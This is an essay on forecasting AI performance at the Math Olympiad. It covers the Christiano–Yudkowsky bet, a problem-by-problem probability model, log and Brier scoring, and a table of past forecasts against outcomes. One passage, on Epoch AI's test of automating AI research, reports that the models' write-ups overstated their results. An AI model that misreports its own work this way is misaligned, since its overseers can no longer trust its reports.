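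General-purpose models reached gold in July 2025. Eight months later, the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a reasoning test that puts players into unfamiliar game-like environments without telling them the rules. People could solve every environment, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. Models that excelled at olympiad problems therefore still lacked abilities that ordinary people have.

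A low score on such a test can partly reflect how the model is connected to it. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but it scored 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The setup may also explain some of the failure in March, though a better one would have had to add nearly 100 points to bring those models level with people.

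The prediction that a general system would win first was half right. OpenAI described its 2025 model as a general-purpose reasoning model, and Gemini could discuss poetry as well as mathematics, but neither was a general intelligence at human level. A bet made in 2019 on "a general system" would have been hard to settle, because the phrase could mean either a system that handles many subjects or one that matches human intelligence.

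### How quickly research results followed

The remaining claim is that people could turn a gold-medal machine, or its methods, into a general intelligence. Original research is a natural place to look for evidence, because Chow had suggested it might be AI-complete and Kelvin's readers had tried to estimate how much harder it was than olympiad mathematics.

| Date | Result | Months after the first gold |
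|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves Erdős's unit distance conjecture | 10 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's agents settle the Navier–Stokes problem | 14 |
| October 2026 | AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 15 |
| November 2026 | Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis | 16 |

In 1946, Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs of points in a plane that lie exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified a disproof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

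The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on November 20. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that it is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean than people have ever written. It is more than 8,000 times as long as AxiomProver's longest Putnam proof mentioned earlier. Williams also reports that independent mathematicians had checked it with several programs by the next day.

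On the commenter's scale, the hardest research problems were 10,000 times as long as IMO problems, and AI systems progressed from solving one to solving the other in sixteen months. The argument that the olympiad was easy because its solutions were short was correct, but it was a poor guide to how soon AI would solve the harder problems.

People still took part in some of this work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result is strong evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together. The core of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm is better evidence of what a model can do alone, since Claude found it with no human input.

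The Riemann proof also depended heavily on automatic checking. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Nobody could have relied on the proof without Lean, and there is no equivalent check for a business plan or legal opinion of that length.

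### Where models with top olympiad scores still failed

In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

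Both models had scored full or nearly full marks in Cline's test on the 2026 IMO problems, but they were poor at inventing training methods. Because the same models did both tasks, weaker technology can't explain their failure.

A lack of checkable results doesn't fully explain the failure. Researchers can measure how well a training method works, but each measurement requires an experiment that takes time and money, while Lean can reject a bad proof step almost immediately. The models also had to decide which ideas were worth testing, whereas olympiad contestants are given the problems to solve.

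Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better but didn't fully solve the task. Both models had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

### Two readings of the same record

People who see a close link between mathematics and general intelligence can point to how quickly AI has advanced. The first gold medal came before the major research results, and within sixteen months AI had also gone from failing ARC-AGI-3 to solving most or all of it. OpenAI had used little olympiad-specific work in 2025, so the methods behind its medal were general from the start. On this view, the failures in AI research reflect a gap that is closing. Williams asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and the olympiad could have been an earlier warning.

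People who see the olympiad as a separate skill can answer that most of these successes came in mathematics, where computers can check the work. ARC-AGI-3 tests something other than mathematics, but it also gives a model a clear score. Success on tasks that can be checked or scored this way doesn't show that a model can run a company or choose a good research question. These people can add that larger models and better training improved many abilities at once, so the olympiad medals and the later results may have had the same causes, without the medals leading to the later results.

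The claim that a gold-medal machine leads to general intelligence has a serious problem: OpenAI and Google DeepMind started with general-purpose models, which could explain both their olympiad results and their later progress outside mathematics. That progress therefore doesn't show that olympiad ability carried over. A fairer test would start with a specialized prover such as AxiomProver and try to extend it to tasks with no formal statement. Nobody seems to have reported success at this, and a company that already has a general model has little reason to try.

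The common cause matters less to a forecaster, because a gold medal can be a useful sign of general progress even if it contributes nothing to that progress. Kelvin's prediction that nothing fundamental would remain was too strong, since large gaps remained on both ARC-AGI-3 and Epoch AI's test after the medal. But readers who dismissed the medal as a narrow trick would have been badly surprised by 2026.

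### What the claim does to a forecast

A forecaster who believes that gold requires general intelligence cannot consistently think gold is more likely than general intelligence by the same date. If in January 2023 the forecaster gave general intelligence a 4% chance of arriving by July 2025, they could give gold at most a 4% chance by then. In the earlier example, combining two routes to gold gave a probability of 56% for the same deadline.

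Someone who is unsure about the claim can average the two figures, weighted by how likely the claim is to be true.

| Confidence that gold requires general intelligence | Highest chance of gold by July 2025 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 0% | 56% |

Even a 10% chance that olympiad mathematics is not AI-complete more than doubles the ceiling, so it matters how sure one is of the claim. The history of chess and go was already a good reason to doubt it in 2023.

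The medal also makes the claim less likely. For a forecaster who was 90% confident in the claim, the chance that it was true and gold arrived was 0.9 × 4%, or 3.6%, and the chance that it was false and gold arrived was 0.1 × 56%, or 5.6%. After the medal, the probability of the claim is 3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 5.6), or 39%. This calculation takes only the date into account. The probability should fall to a small fraction of 39% once the forecaster learns that models of that period also failed a test that people could pass.

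Forecasts of general intelligence itself need a separate calculation. Suppose someone gives it a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, and thinks gold by 2025 was twice as likely if it does arrive by then as if it doesn't. The medal should raise their odds from 1:4 to 1:2, and their probability from 20% to 33%. That is a substantial increase, but much smaller than if gold really required general intelligence, in which case the medal would justify near certainty.

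## Estimating the probability for a given year

The best-documented estimates of the probability that an AI would win gold at the IMO come from a public disagreement between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was at the 2008 olympiad, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both gave a probability years in advance, and Christiano explained his in enough detail for others to reconstruct it.

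### The terms

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the IMO in November 2021. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) recorded their predictions the following February, just after OpenAI announced its Lean prover. Each had estimated the probability that an AI built before the contest could win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge. Christiano put it below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They staked only their credit as forecasters, not money.

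Christiano also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem on one of those four papers. He would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing each paper, but thought it better to commit to a rule. Under the rule, problem 6 counted as the hardest unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those two cases, problem 3 counted instead. This steers the choice away from geometry and toward combinatorics, where he expected machines to do worst.

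He thought a bronze or silver medal was much more likely, at perhaps 20%. He also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that reshapes the whole economy, from 25% to about 40%.

Yudkowsky had less basis for his figure. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, then put the chance of the Grand Challenge being met by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky thought this was too low and doubled it. He argued that people can rarely see more than two years ahead in a field like this, so no one has enough foresight to be confident that something won't happen within four. Christiano invited him to go higher, since a bolder forecast would earn more if it came true. Yudkowsky didn't, and Christiano treated the number as exactly 16%.

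### What "by the end of 2025" meant

Yudkowsky referred to the technical capability "existing by end of 2025", while Christiano's terms required an AI built before the IMO. A model finished in October 2025 and tested on that July's IMO problems could therefore count under Yudkowsky's version but not under Christiano's.

The difference mattered to people betting on the outcome. The Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Its title included "by 2025" until July 2024, when this changed to "by the end of 2025". The qualifying years listed were 2023, 2024 and 2025, although the terms quoted in the listing began with 2022.

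Traders argued over whether somebody could settle the question early by giving a new model the 2024 IMO problems. One thought a gold score should count if OpenAI confirmed the model had never seen the problems. Another, Eric Neyman, replied that a model built after the 2024 contest could not meet the requirement that it be "built before the IMO". According to Manifold, Christiano then ruled that only the 2025 contest still mattered.

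Before that contest he published a long list of rules for judging it. Proofs could be in prose or any formal language, and there was no partial credit. The system had 4.5 hours for each day's problems and could write many proofs for a problem, but had to choose one to submit. By July 15, the software and computers had to exist and the developers had to have chosen their settings. A company could not run a hundred attempts and report the best, though the rules allowed one attempt each from a hundred companies.

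Christiano said he would have given 10%, not 8%, if companies had until the end of the year to try the 2025 paper. His estimate would have been much higher if any past paper had counted. The wording that traders argued over could therefore raise the estimate by about two percentage points or by far more, depending on how it was read.

In the end, the readings all gave the same result. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their gold-medal scores within a week of the exam, and neither needed partial credit. The market resolved "yes" on December 9, 2025, and a commenter on Christiano's post noted that he had confirmed it.

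### How Christiano got to 8%

His first estimates were much more extreme. In November 2021 he gave about a 1% chance of gold by 2024, and then less than 4% by the end of 2025. He later went through the ten IMO papers from 2011 to 2020 and judged how a very good automated prover would do on each. The table shows his verdicts beside the thresholds from the IMO's *Results*.

| Year | Gold threshold | Complete solutions needed | Christiano's verdict |
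|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 28 | 4 | Possible |
| 2012 | 28 | 4 | Tough but possible |
| 2013 | 31 | 5 | Unlikely |
| 2014 | 29 | 5 | Unlikely |
| 2015 | 26 | 4 | Possible |
| 2016 | 29 | 5 | Unlikely |
| 2017 | 25 | 4 | Tough but possible |
| 2018 | 31 | 5 | Tough but possible |
| 2019 | 31 | 5 | Tough but possible |
| 2020 | 31 | 5 | Unlikely |

He had remembered gold as usually requiring five problems. Four were enough in four of these ten years, including the years of both papers he thought a machine could manage. All four papers he considered hopeless for a machine had a higher threshold. In a year when four problems are enough, a prover could leave two unsolved and still win gold.

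A company would also get several tries. It might win bronze one year, see that gold was within reach, and come back the next. Christiano wrote that with four chances, one of the exam papers was fairly likely to be quite easy for a machine, and that this possibility dominated his estimate. He doubled his forecast within days, although AI had made no progress in that time. In 2025, he told Manifold's traders that he had probably made the classic mistake of overestimating how hard tasks in his own field are.

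Nobody can know the gold threshold in advance, because the jury votes on it. According to Myers (2026), *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, since 2015 the jurors have seen only how many medals of each kind a proposal would give, and not the scores behind them, so that it is harder for them to favor their own students. In 2024 the jury gave 58 gold medals, with a threshold of 29. Several formulas that Myers tested against past decisions would have given 46, with a higher threshold.

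Christiano mainly feared that a traditional prover would win gold by solving only four problems in a year with a low threshold. In the four years his forecast covered, the gold thresholds were 34, 32, 29 and 35, so a machine that earned no partial credit always needed five solutions. General language models won gold by solving five problems.

### Was gold much likelier than the hardest problem?

Christiano gave gold a probability of 8% and solving the hardest problem 4%, making gold only about twice as likely. A former jury member of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest reputed to be harder than the IMO, objected in the comments that the gap should be far larger.

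The objection starts from the premise that juries avoid problems a good student can solve by mechanical work in the time available. They still accept problems where that work would take a student many hours, and a program can do it quickly. A geometry solver could therefore score 14 points on a paper with two geometry problems. To reach four solutions, the machine would then need to solve one problem in algebra or number theory and the easiest combinatorics problem, which the commenter gave a better than even chance of being solved by machine by 2024.

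The 2015 paper shows how lucky a machine could get. According to the commenter, its five easiest problems for a program were these:

- problem 1, an easy one in combinatorics
- problem 2, a Diophantine equation
- problems 3 and 4, both geometry that coordinates can handle
- problem 5, a functional equation

A set of specialized solvers might have scored 35 on this paper, nine points above the threshold, with no chance of solving problem 6. The commenter thought the two probabilities could be close only if the forecast was restricted to general problem-solving models, because those would have no special routines built in.

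Another reader raised the opposite objection and thought a machine was *more* likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold. The rule picks the hardest problem by position and type, so it may pick one that is easy for a machine. Problem 3 of 2005 is an inequality in three variables that a good sum-of-squares tactic proves in one line. If problem 6 that year had been geometry, the rule would have picked this inequality as the hardest problem.

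Christiano put the chance of such an inequality appearing in the hardest slot at 2–3% a year, or about 10% over four contests. If one appeared, he gave a serious effort a 50% chance of solving it. Multiplying the two gives 5%, which is more than the 4% he had given to all routes together. He kept his forecast, but said it would be fair to count it against him if an AI won that way.

The jury member had the better argument. A machine can win gold by solving any of several combinations of ordinary problems, whereas the hardest problem is one specific problem that usually resists routine methods. The two achievements didn't coincide in 2025 even among general models, two of which won gold without solving problem 6.

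### Whether the hardest-problem forecast held

No AI is known to have come near a medal in 2022 or 2023, so the real tests were the next two papers.

In 2024, problem 3 was combinatorics. It concerns an infinite sequence in which, from some point on, each term is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far (IMO, 2024). Problem 6, the functional equation that AlphaProof solved, was algebra. That combination triggers the second exception, so problem 3 counted. Google DeepMind's systems didn't solve it.

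In 2025, problem 3 was number theory and problem 6, the tiling puzzle, was combinatorics. Neither exception applied, so problem 6 counted, and no AI solved it. Christiano's forecast therefore held in both years. It would have failed in 2026, when the leading systems solved every problem.

If the rule had said "problem 6" with no exception for algebra, the forecast would have been right in 2024 only because AlphaProof took two to three days. Epoch AI made no such exception in 2025. Shortly before the contest, its analyst gave a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or produce a creative solution to any problem. Both gold-medal models solved problem 3, which turned out to be of medium difficulty.

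### A small model of one contest

The reasoning so far can be turned into a simple spreadsheet calculation. The inputs are the chance of solving each problem, the number of solutions gold requires, and the chance that somebody enters with a capable machine.

This example uses an olympiad paper laid out like the one from 2015 and a prover of the kind Christiano had in mind in 2022. The chances are illustrative and reflect the differences between problem types that earlier results suggest.

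| Problem | Type | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy combinatorics | 50% |
| 2 | Number theory | 30% |
| 3 | Geometry | 70% |
| 4 | Geometry | 70% |
| 5 | Algebra | 30% |
| 6 | Hard combinatorics | 2% |

Assume for now that success on one problem says nothing about success on another. The chance of solving the first five is then

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.022, or 2.2%.

The machine could also solve problem 6 and miss one of the others, which adds 0.3%. So it has a 2.5% chance of solving at least five problems. The fifteen ways to solve exactly four of the six problems have a combined probability of 14.8%. The chance of solving at least four is therefore 17.3%, about seven times the chance of solving at least five.

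From 2000 to 2021, four complete solutions were enough for gold in seven years out of 22, or about a third. Weighting the two cases accordingly gives

⅓ × 17.3% + ⅔ × 2.5% = 7.4%.

This is the chance of gold if somebody enters with such a machine, which was far from certain in 2022. If the chance of such an entry is 30%, the chance of gold in a given year falls to 2.2%.

Christiano's 8% over four independent contests is about 2.1% per contest by the hazard-rate formula, and Yudkowsky's 16% is 4.3%. The model's estimate is close to Christiano's. This shows what someone had to believe to hold his view, but not that he was right, since other inputs would fit as well. With these inputs, gold is also nearly four times as likely as a solution to problem 6, which supports the jury member's view.

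The 7.4% estimate is a little too low because the model treats the threshold as unrelated to the machine's chances. When an exam has many problems that are hard for students but routine for machines, the machine solves more problems and the threshold drops.

### From one contest to four

If the four contests are independent, the chance of at least one gold is 1 − (1 − 0.022)⁴, or 8.6%. But the years are linked, because a company that decides in 2022 to build an olympiad prover will probably still be working on it in 2024. If no company tries to build one, there will be no gold in any of the four years.

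Suppose that a single decision covers the whole period, so that a capable machine enters either all four contests or none. The chance of gold is then 30% of the chance that such a machine wins at least once in four tries:

0.3 × (1 − (1 − 0.074)⁴) = 0.3 × 0.265 = 8.0%.

The correlation barely matters here because the machine would seldom win twice. It matters more for the stronger machine in the right-hand column, whose chance of solving each of the six problems is 20 percentage points higher.

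| How the four years are linked | Prover as above | Stronger prover |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8.6% | 36% |
| One decision covers all four entries | 8.0% | 25% |
| Same result every year | 2.2% | 10% |

The last row is an extreme case in which extra contests add nothing. The papers do differ from year to year, as Christiano's argument from four chances requires.

### Which input moves the answer most

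The next table raises each input by 20 percentage points and leaves the rest alone. The four-year figures assume independent contests.

| Input raised by 20 points | Gold in one year | Gold in four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 9% |
| Easy combinatorics | 2.9% | 11% |
| Share of years in which four solutions are enough | 3.1% | 12% |
| Both geometry problems | 3.4% | 13% |
| Hard combinatorics | 3.5% | 13% |
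| Chance of a capable entry | 3.7% | 14% |
| Number theory and algebra | 4.4% | 16% |
| All six problems | 10.4% | 36% |

Of the individual inputs, the chances of solving the number theory and algebra problems affect the estimate most. The prover already does well at geometry, so these two problems usually determine whether it gets a fourth or fifth solution. Raising only these two chances is enough to move the estimate from Christiano's number to Yudkowsky's.

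Better results on all six problems raise the yearly chance by 8.2 percentage points (last row), more than the 5.3-point total of the separate gains from the four kinds of problem. The combined gain is larger because a medal requires solving several problems on the same paper.

Treating the problems as independent makes the estimate too low, because a new method is likely to help with most of an exam paper. A forecaster should allow for such a method even without knowing what it is. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that someone enters a general machine that solves each of the first five problems 90% of the time and problem 6 10% of the time. It would have a 72% chance of winning gold. Adding it to the model raises the yearly chance of a gold from 2.2% to 4.3%, and the chance over four years to 16%.

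A 3% allowance for a surprise could account for the whole gap between the two forecasters. Christiano guessed at the time that Yudkowsky's expectations were simply more spread out than his own. Christiano's problem-by-problem method was a good way to estimate how much a prover like OpenAI's might improve, but it assigned little probability to a kind of machine he wasn't picturing. He also thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard combinatorics.

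### Progress and effort

Christiano wrote that in 2022 there was almost no trend to extrapolate, because OpenAI's solutions to two adapted problems were about all that any learned prover had achieved at this level. There was also little effort to base a forecast on, since few companies had invested much in theorem proving. In the original exchange, he tried to set aside whatever he knew about the laboratories' plans.

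Signs that AI was improving faster than forecast appeared soon afterward. In 2022, a Manifold trader linked to a review of forecasts for MATH, a collection of school contest problems. Models had improved on these problems much faster in a year than forecasters had predicted. By July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems had solved four IMO problems, though too slowly to count. In 2025, Christiano said that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

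Even specialists still found it hard to tell how much effort AI labs were putting into the olympiad. In *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), a forum thread from two weeks before the contest, Andy Jiang expected Google's internal model to score at least 30 points and the best general models to score between 8 and 21. Jiang also thought that OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI were probably building olympiad systems in secret. But the mathematician Patrick Massot had heard that the AlphaProof team didn't want to compete, because a gold medal would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure. Massot added that this could be a bluff.

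A forecaster in early July 2025 could have put both kinds of news into the model. After the 2024 result, reasonable chances might have been 90% for geometry, 75% for number theory and algebra, 60% for easy combinatorics and 10% for hard combinatorics. The chance of a capable entry might have been 90%, because several rich companies were interested.

| Inputs | Chance of gold in one year |
|---|---|
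| Ability and effort as in 2022 | 2% |
| Effort updated to 2025 | 7% |
| Ability updated to 2025 | 14% |
| Both updated | 41% |

Neither update would have been enough alone, because the two multiply. Other forecasts from that time differ widely. Epoch AI's analyst gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google published a result, and expected a gold to come on an exam with little hard combinatorics. The Manifold market stood at 45% at one point and had jumped to 85% at another. The commentary *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* says that traders on prediction markets had thought gold unlikely that year.

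Epoch AI found that five of the exam's six problems were of medium difficulty or easier, which had happened only once before since 2000. The easier problems helped AI systems, but they also helped the students, which raised the threshold to 35 points. The imaginary forecaster's estimate of 41% would have been 28% with a threshold of five solutions and 65% with a threshold of four.

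## Scoring forecasts and reading the record

Christiano gave AI an 8% probability of reaching gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both forecasters had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky's estimate was closer to the outcome, and scoring rules measure the size of that difference.

### The log score and the Brier score

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and halving the probability lowers the score by one bit. The highest possible score is 0, for a forecaster who was certain of the right outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. For example, Christiano's Brier score for the gold medal is (1 − 0.08)², or 0.846.

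| | Forecast of 8% | Forecast of 16% | Better forecast, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score after a yes | −3.64 bits | −2.64 bits | 16%, by 1 bit |
| Log score after a no | −0.12 bits | −0.25 bits | 8%, by 0.13 bits |
| Brier score after a yes | 0.846 | 0.706 | 16%, by 0.141 |
| Brier score after a no | 0.006 | 0.026 | 8%, by 0.019 |

Christiano announced the log version before the event. Yudkowsky would gain 1 bit over Christiano if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain an eighth of a bit over Yudkowsky if none did. The amounts are so unequal because both men expected no AI to win gold, so that outcome would have barely separated their scores.

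The two rules differ most for extreme forecasts. If Christiano had said 1% instead of 8%, his Brier score after the medal would have risen only from 0.846 to 0.980, but his log score would have dropped by another 3 bits. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a log score can fall without limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can never make up the loss with later forecasts.

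### Why honest probabilities score best

Forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate if their score is the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who believes an event has an 8% chance and says so expects 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.853 points, but would expect 0.92 points by saying 0%.

The Brier score removes that temptation. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, the expected score is

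p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero only if q = p, so any other q makes the expected score worse.

A forecaster who believes p and states q expects a log score of p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Raising q slightly increases the expected score from a yes in proportion to p/q and reduces the expected score from a no in proportion to (1 − p)/(1 − q). These effects balance only at q = p. If Yudkowsky believed 16% but said 8%, he would expect to lose 0.16 × 1 bit and gain 0.84 × 0.13 bits compared with saying 16%, a net loss of 0.05 bits.

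Statisticians call such rules proper. They reward honesty only if the forecaster cares about the average score. In a contest where only first place wins a prize, a forecast more extreme than the forecaster believes can have a better chance of winning.

### What one result is worth

A gold medal was twice as likely if 16% was the right probability as if 8% was. Someone who had considered the two figures equally plausible should now favor 16% by 2 to 1, which leaves a one-in-three chance that 8% was right. If no AI had won gold, they should have favored 8% by only 1.1 to 1.

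Play money gives the same result. Christiano and Yudkowsky each start with 1,000 units and divide them between yes and no according to their beliefs. Christiano puts 80 on yes and 920 on no, while Yudkowsky puts 160 on yes and 840 on no. They then split the 2,000-unit pot in proportion to what each put on the correct outcome. After a yes, Yudkowsky has 1,333 units and Christiano has 667. After a no, Christiano would have had 1,045 and Yudkowsky 955.

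Christiano first wrote that people who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano if the bet resolved yes. A commenter objected that this was far too strong, because neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested a factor of 1.05 after a yes and 1.005 after a no. Christiano replied that the doubling follows if the two forecasts are the only evidence. But people already knew other things about both forecasters, and the bet compared a few hours of thought by each, while people wanted to compare their overall views of AI. He moved the claim to a footnote and agreed that it was unreasonable as advice.

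The commenter was right about how far to trust either man on other subjects. Another reader of the same post forecast 30% and, when asked for the reasoning, cited only an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. That forecast scores 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky's and 1.9 bits better than Christiano's, but few people would give that reader's views on the future of AI nearly four times the weight of Christiano's.

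More results would help, but it would take many. If 16% were the right probability for each of many independent questions, a forecaster who always said 16% would gain an average of 0.05 bits per question over one who always said 8%. It would take about 87 questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the first forecaster, and the IMO takes place only once a year.

### The forecasts on record

The longest-running public forecast is Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021). In early 2022, just after OpenAI announced its Lean prover, the community's median date was December 26, 2032. Another weighting of the same forecasts gave April 2035.

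Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about AI and other global risks. Some were experts in these fields. Others were superforecasters, generalists with strong records on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The figures for mathematics come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

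Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group built the MATH benchmark of contest problems, paid for forecasts of the best score any AI would reach on it. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the predictions with the first result. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) did the same for the next year and included his own forecast.

The oldest entries are bets on automated proof that the computer scientist Josef Urban made in a 2014 talk in Paris and restated in *Training Enigmas, Cops, and Other Thinking Creatures* (Urban, 2022). Two of them concern Mizar, a large library of formal mathematics, and Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. When Urban made the bets, programs could prove about 40% of the main theorems in the two collections.

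The newest forecasts come from a survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 and from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes the survey, and Cotra published ten predictions about AI abilities on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026.

| Date | Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Urban | When will programs prove 60% of the main Mizar and Flyspeck theorems, on 2014 hardware? | By 2024 | 2021 |
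| 2014 | Urban | When will they prove 80%? | By 2034 | Not yet due |
| 2014 | Urban | When will programs correctly translate half the main statements in master's-level textbooks? | By 2039 | Largely done for one textbook by January 2026 |
| August–September 2021 | Hypermind forecasters, for Steinhardt | Best MATH score on June 30, 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Early 2022 | Metaculus community | "When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal" at the IMO? | December 2032 | Gold-level score by July 2026 |
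| February 2022 | Christiano | Will an AI built before the contest win gold at an IMO from 2022 to 2025? | 8% | Yes |
| February 2022 | Yudkowsky | The same | 16% | Yes |
| Early 2022 | Manifold traders | Will an AI win IMO gold in 2025 or earlier? | 58%, then 40% | Yes |
| July 2022 | Steinhardt | Best MATH score on June 30, 2023 | Median slightly too high | 69.6% |
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters, for the Forecasting Research Institute | Will an AI reach IMO gold by 2025? | 2.3% | Yes |
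| June–October 2022 | Experts, for the Forecasting Research Institute | The same | 8.6% | Yes |
| Around the start of 2025 | Survey median, in Epoch AI | Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Before July 2025 | Manifold traders | Gold by the end of 2025, as above | 45% | Yes |
| January 2026 | Cotra | Will an AI solve the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO? | About 80% | Yes |
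| January 2026 | Cotra | Will an AI write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue in 2026? | About 20% | Disputed |

The early Manifold prices were weak evidence of what informed people believed, even though they look impressive. Traders have little reason to correct a price they think is wrong when the market pays out only in the distant future. The trader who pushed the price from 58% down to 40% called the trade a steal, but expected it to tie up the money for years.

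Urban's textbook bet is the hardest to judge. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes how a language model and a proof checker, working in a loop, turned much of a standard topology textbook into formal mathematics. Most of the work took two weeks and about $100 in subscription fees. The result included proofs, which the bet didn't require. But the model sometimes wrote a special case instead of the general statement, so a person still had to check the translations. One book is also only a small part of a master's curriculum.

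### Which way the errors ran

Most of the forecasts for mathematics were too late or too low. The 2032 date was more than seven years after the first gold-medal score. The superforecasters' 2.3% gave them a log loss of 5.4 bits, compared with 3.5 bits for the experts' 8.6%.

The revisions also all moved the date earlier. According to a series an X user posted after the 2025 contest, the median predicted date for an AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021. It moved to 2029 a year later, then to 2028 and 2026. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way the next revision will go. Each year without a medal should also have pushed the date back a little, so news of progress must have outweighed that. Forecasters may have been surprised by fast progress several times in a row, but slow updating would produce the same pattern.

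General pessimism about technology doesn't explain the errors. The same tournament participants overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tons and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In Steinhardt's contest, forecasters also overestimated how quickly AI systems would improve at recognizing images altered to fool them.

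A few forecasts about mathematics were right or slightly too high. Christiano thought it unlikely (4%) that an AI would solve the hardest problem by 2025, and none did. Steinhardt's 2022 forecast for the MATH benchmark was slightly too optimistic, as the result fell at its 41st percentile.

### Whether forecasters had a trend to follow

One possible explanation is that olympiad results showed no trend, as Christiano noted in 2022. Urban's bets suggest that a trend does help, since Urban knew in 2014 what share of the theorems programs could prove and how quickly that share was growing. Programs reached the 60% mark after seven years instead of ten. Metaculus forecasters had no comparable record for the olympiad. In early 2022 they expected a wait of almost eleven years, but the first gold-level score came in less than three and a half.

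Urban (2016), in *Talk on Formal Verification*, also claimed little precision, calling a related bet "just a wild guess" based on current results, the speed of recent progress and some ideas worth trying soon. Asked when a machine would prove Fermat's Last Theorem, Urban declined to say, but by 2022 had named 2070 for a fully automated proof.

The lack of a trend makes forecasting harder, but it doesn't explain why so many people missed in the same direction. A forecaster with little evidence should spread the probability widely, including over early dates. Christiano accepted this in advance, writing that a gold medal would be evidence that his error bars were too narrow.

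Forecasters could also have looked at how quickly scores usually rise on new tests. When Steinhardt's first forecasts came in, the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and researchers had tried only a few models. A reader of his review pointed out that on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. The reader admitted to finding this example after the fact, and one benchmark isn't enough to establish a base rate.

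Some of the overconfidence may have come from Hypermind's website, which limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for forecasts from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which used a tool without that limit. The score that AI reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, who had forecast on Hypermind, said his MATH forecast hadn't reached the limit. He said he would probably have given high scores more weight with a more flexible tool, but he was 90% sure the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

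### Methods nobody had planned for

The jump in MATH scores came from Google's Minerva model. Its 50.3% result was released on June 30, 2022, the day the forecasts closed. If Google had waited one more day, the best score would have been about 7%, and the prediction of 12.7% would have been too high. Even a forecaster who anticipated Minerva would have needed luck to predict that the result would come out in time.

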